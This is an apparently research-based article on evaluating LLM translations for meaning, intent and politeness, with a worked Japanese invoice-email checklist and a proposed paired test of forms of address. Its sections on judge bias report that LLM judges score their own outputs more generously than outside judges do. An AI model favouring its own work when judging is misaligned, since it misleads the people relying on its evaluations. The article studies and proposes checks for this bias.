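Korean shows the widest gap between meaning and social fit. In one scene, a superior asks a subordinate a sarcastic question in Bengali. Gemini's Korean translation used polite endings, which made the question sound sincere and hid who was in charge. In another, a Korean speaker's casual remark to a friend became formal written Arabic with masculine grammar, although the speaker was a woman. CometKiwi ranked both translations in its top quarter, and two LLM-based methods for marking errors found none in either.

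Standard scores could separate strong systems from weak ones, but they barely distinguished the strongest systems' good translations from their bad ones. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations that CometKiwi ranked in its bottom quarter, 62.0 per cent met at least nine-tenths of their criteria. Of those in its top quarter, 10.7 per cent met no more than six-tenths. A company could reasonably use CometKiwi to reject a broken translation system, but not to decide which translated emails from a good system need a human check.

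### How reliable is the checklist judge?

Haznitrama and Oh tested three possible judges by changing the questions or the translations in ways that should have predictable effects.

| Judge | Answers changed by rewording | Points lost when questions were reversed | Planted errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 6.1 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 23.7 | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.7% | 58.0 | 81% |

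Reversing a question means, for example, asking whether a translation is too blunt instead of whether it is suitably polite. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 96.6 to 38.6 per cent when the questions were reversed, so its yes answers seem to have depended on how the question was worded. Gemini was the most stable, but it missed about a fifth of the planted errors, and its detection rate was lowest for errors in social fit.

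Eleven native speakers then answered a sample of the same questions. They agreed with Gemini 75.4 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other in the three languages for which figures were available (69 to 77 per cent). But they answered yes to roughly 80 per cent of the questions that several of them shared, so a judge that always answered yes would have agreed with them about as often as Gemini did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.40 for Gemini. The speakers couldn't read the source languages, which made some questions hard for them to answer.

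When people and Gemini disagreed, Gemini was usually stricter. Haznitrama and Oh used the human answers to estimate what the pass rates would have been if people had judged everything. The Korean pass rate rose from 61.2 to 80.0 per cent and the Indonesian from 70.0 to 83.8, but the Arabic only from 54.5 to 56.2. The estimates are rough, but the corrections were smallest for meaning, so some of the decline from layer to layer in the table probably comes from Gemini judging tone too strictly.

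The choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of judge. In a small pilot with five Indonesian–Korean conversations for each of two systems, the opening lines scored 22 to 24 points higher on the checklist designed for whole conversations than on the more demanding one for single lines. A pass rate of 80 per cent therefore means little unless readers know which questions were asked.

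### Scoring two versions of the invoice email

The buyer's Japanese email shows how this can affect a decision. Here are two possible translations for Mr Tanaka, the supplier she has never met.

> **Blunt version:** Kono seikyūsho wa uketoremasen. Kin'yōbi made ni shūsei-go no seikyūsho o okutte kudasai.
>
> (I can't accept this invoice. Please send the corrected invoice by Friday.)

> **Humble version:** Tanaka-sama. Itsumo o-sewa ni natte orimasu. Watashi no kakunin-busoku de mōshiwake gozaimasen ga, kochira no seikyūsho wa o-uke suru no ga muzukashii ka to zonjimasu. Kin'yōbi made ni shūsei-go no seikyūsho o o-okuri itadakemasu deshō ka.
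>
> (Dear Mr Tanaka, Thank you for your continued support. I am very sorry for my failure to check properly, but I think it may be difficult to accept this invoice. Might I receive the favour of your sending the corrected invoice by Friday?)

The questions on social fit draw partly on the features that Tenzer and colleagues looked for in Japanese emails, such as how the writer addresses the reader and whether an apology comes before a request.

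| Question | Layer | Blunt | Humble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it ask for a corrected invoice? | Meaning | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does it give Friday as the deadline? | Meaning | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Does it avoid adding facts or admissions? | Meaning | Yes | No |
| 4. Is it clear that she refuses this invoice? | Purpose | Yes | No |
| 5. Is the second request a request and not an order? | Purpose | No | Yes |
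| 6. Will Mr Tanaka know what to do next? | Purpose | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Are the verb endings polite throughout? | Social fit | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Does it address him by surname and a respectful suffix? | Social fit | No | Yes |
| 9. Does it open with a customary business greeting? | Social fit | No | Yes |
| 10. Does it soften the refusal with a conventional apology? | Social fit | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **6/10** | **8/10** |

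The humble version scores higher than the blunt one, although it blames the buyer and leaves her refusal in doubt. The blunt version is rude but conveys what she meant. The Japanese version in the opening section has a conventional apology and a clear refusal but no greeting. It also scores 8, so by this measure it is no better than the version that invents an admission of fault.

Her brief allowed a greeting but didn't require one, so questions 8 and 9 are arguably unfair. Removing them changes the result, with the blunt and humble versions tying at 6 out of 8 and the opening section's version getting full marks.

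A better rule for this email would be to make questions 3 and 4 compulsory, because the buyer ruled out those errors in her brief. A translation that failed either would be unacceptable however polite it was, and the other questions would rank those that passed. The person who writes the brief should choose the compulsory questions, because she knows which mistakes would harm her most.

### Bias shared by the judge and the translator

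LLM judges are now the best automatic way to measure general translation quality. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, says that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly beat chrF and two versions of COMET at WMT26, the 2026 edition of an annual competition that compares automatic scores with human ones. But a judge may have learned from much the same text as the translator and share its habits. If both treat hedging as politeness, the judge will reward a translation that hedges too much.

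Studies suggest that LLM judges also favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every LLM judge tested on medical questions ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, and removing the scoring guide didn't weaken it. In translation, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) finds more of this bias in languages with little training text, where each model uses a narrow and recognisable set of phrases. Speakers of those languages are also the hardest for researchers to recruit to check the judges' scores.

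*Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons between model families can confuse favouritism with a correct judgement that one model is better. In all 12 set-ups tested in *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), the judge inside a translation system scored that system's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did. The paper calls this self-preference, but a judge that scored all translations generously would produce the same gap. The paper's advice to use one judge while producing translations and another to report results is sensible in either case.

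Haznitrama and Oh checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured its own translations when judging them. It scored them 0.3 points higher than Grok 4.3 did and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro did, so they conclude that it didn't. However, it scored translations by two weaker models 10 to 22 points lower than the other judges did, a much larger gap than for its own. Gemini may just be strict about bad translations, and one of the weaker models was also from Google, so it wasn't simply favouring Google's models. But the check doesn't rule out an advantage for Gemini. It also covers only the answers to the questions, and Gemini had written the questions too.

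Merx and colleagues' study has a similar problem, since Google made the judge and the model that drafted the briefs, as well as the Gemma models. The gains were about as large for Alibaba's Qwen, so bias towards Google's models is unlikely to explain them. Qwen could still have learned the same conventions for casual messages as the judge.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily remove bias. *M-GATE* (2026) used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found only a small preference for their own companies' models, mostly in the Google judge. But it notes that comparing judges can't reveal a bias they all share, such as a liking for phrases typical of LLMs. Detecting that requires human judgments. One could mix in human translations that native readers had already rated as natural and see whether the judges marked them down.

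### A test that changes only the relationship

None of these measures isolates how a model addresses someone when the English doesn't specify the relationship. In Merx and colleagues' formality test, the formal and informal descriptions could differ in setting and audience as well as relationship, so the test doesn't show which of these the model used.

A better test would change only who the reader is and keep the email and the rest of the brief the same. The buyer's request for a corrected invoice could go to a supplier she has never met or to one who is an old friend. The English must not contain clues such as "sir" or "mate". Other emails could go to a boss, a new trainee, or an employee much older than the writer, where age and rank conflict. For Korean, some items should keep the same listener and change only the person spoken about, from a grandfather to a younger brother, to check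 whether the model treats honorifics and speech levels separately.

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a Japanese test that comes close to measuring faithfulness to intent. In one type of question, the model is told, for example, that a junior employee is speaking to a client's senior manager, and must choose a verb form. The four wrong options mean the same as the right one but have the wrong register, so understanding the sentence isn't enough to answer correctly. The test has 56 questions of each type. Native speakers have not independently checked them, though such checks are planned. The test is also multiple choice, and a model that recognises the right form may not use it in a whole email.

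Scoring should be by pairs. The model gets a point only if both translations suit their readers:

*pair accuracy = pairs with both translations right / all pairs*

With 100 pairs, a model that always wrote *Sie* would get half of the 200 translations right but score zero. A model that chose at random would score about 25 per cent. Dividing by all pairs, including those with no recognisable marker, avoids the weakness of formality accuracy.

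Native readers could do the scoring without a judge or a word list. They would see the two translations in random order and say which was meant for the friend. If they couldn't tell, the model had ignored the relationship. If they could, they would also say whether each translation suited its reader, because a translation can be recognisably friendly but too familiar. A bilingual checker would confirm that the refusal and the deadline were the same in both.

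The test also needs pairs in which the form of address should not change. If two briefs differ only in whether the invoice is for chairs or lamps, a switch from *Sie* to *du* is an error. Speakers of each language must supply the right answers, because customs for addressing strangers differ and a single answer key would mark some correct translations wrong.

### When native speakers disagree

Speakers of the same language won't always agree either. Some disagreements have a correct answer. For example, if one reader thinks a Korean verb honours the speaker's grandfather and another thinks it honours the listener, a grammar specialist can decide. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of political judgements, separates such differences in competence from differences that follow from who people are. It recommends giving more weight to accurate annotators in the first case and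 keeping the range of answers in the second.

A young employee at a start-up and a retired bank customer may disagree about whether *du* is appropriate, and neither has to be wrong. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which concerns sexism in Arabic, cites evidence from other language tasks that such disagreement persists as researchers collect more answers. A larger panel would therefore measure the split more accurately but wouldn't remove it.

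A panel that judges a translation should resemble the intended readers as closely as possible. If a bank is emailing its retired customers, what retired people think of *du* should count for more than what the bank's young marketing staff think. If the brief specifies only "a German customer", the panel should include different ages, regions and occupations, and the results should show how each group answered. The author has the final say on what she meant, such as whether she intended a refusal to be firm, but not on how the translation sounds to a German. An LLM judge can extend the panel's judgements to more translations if its ratings match those of the relevant group, but it shouldn't break a tie between people.

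Some researchers score a model by how closely its answers match the spread of human answers. This measure is better suited to simulating a survey than to translating a letter. If 60 per cent of a bank's customers prefer *Sie* and 40 per cent prefer *du*, choosing at random in those proportions would match the spread but give about half of the customers the form they didn't want, while always writing *Sie* would do so for only 40 per cent.

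The majority's preference isn't always the best guide, because one mistake can be worse than the other. Suppose 60 per cent of readers slightly prefer *du*, but half of the rest would find it insulting, while nobody minds *Sie* much. *Sie* is then the safer choice for a customer the bank knows nothing about. A test should therefore ask readers which version they prefer and whether the other would offend them.
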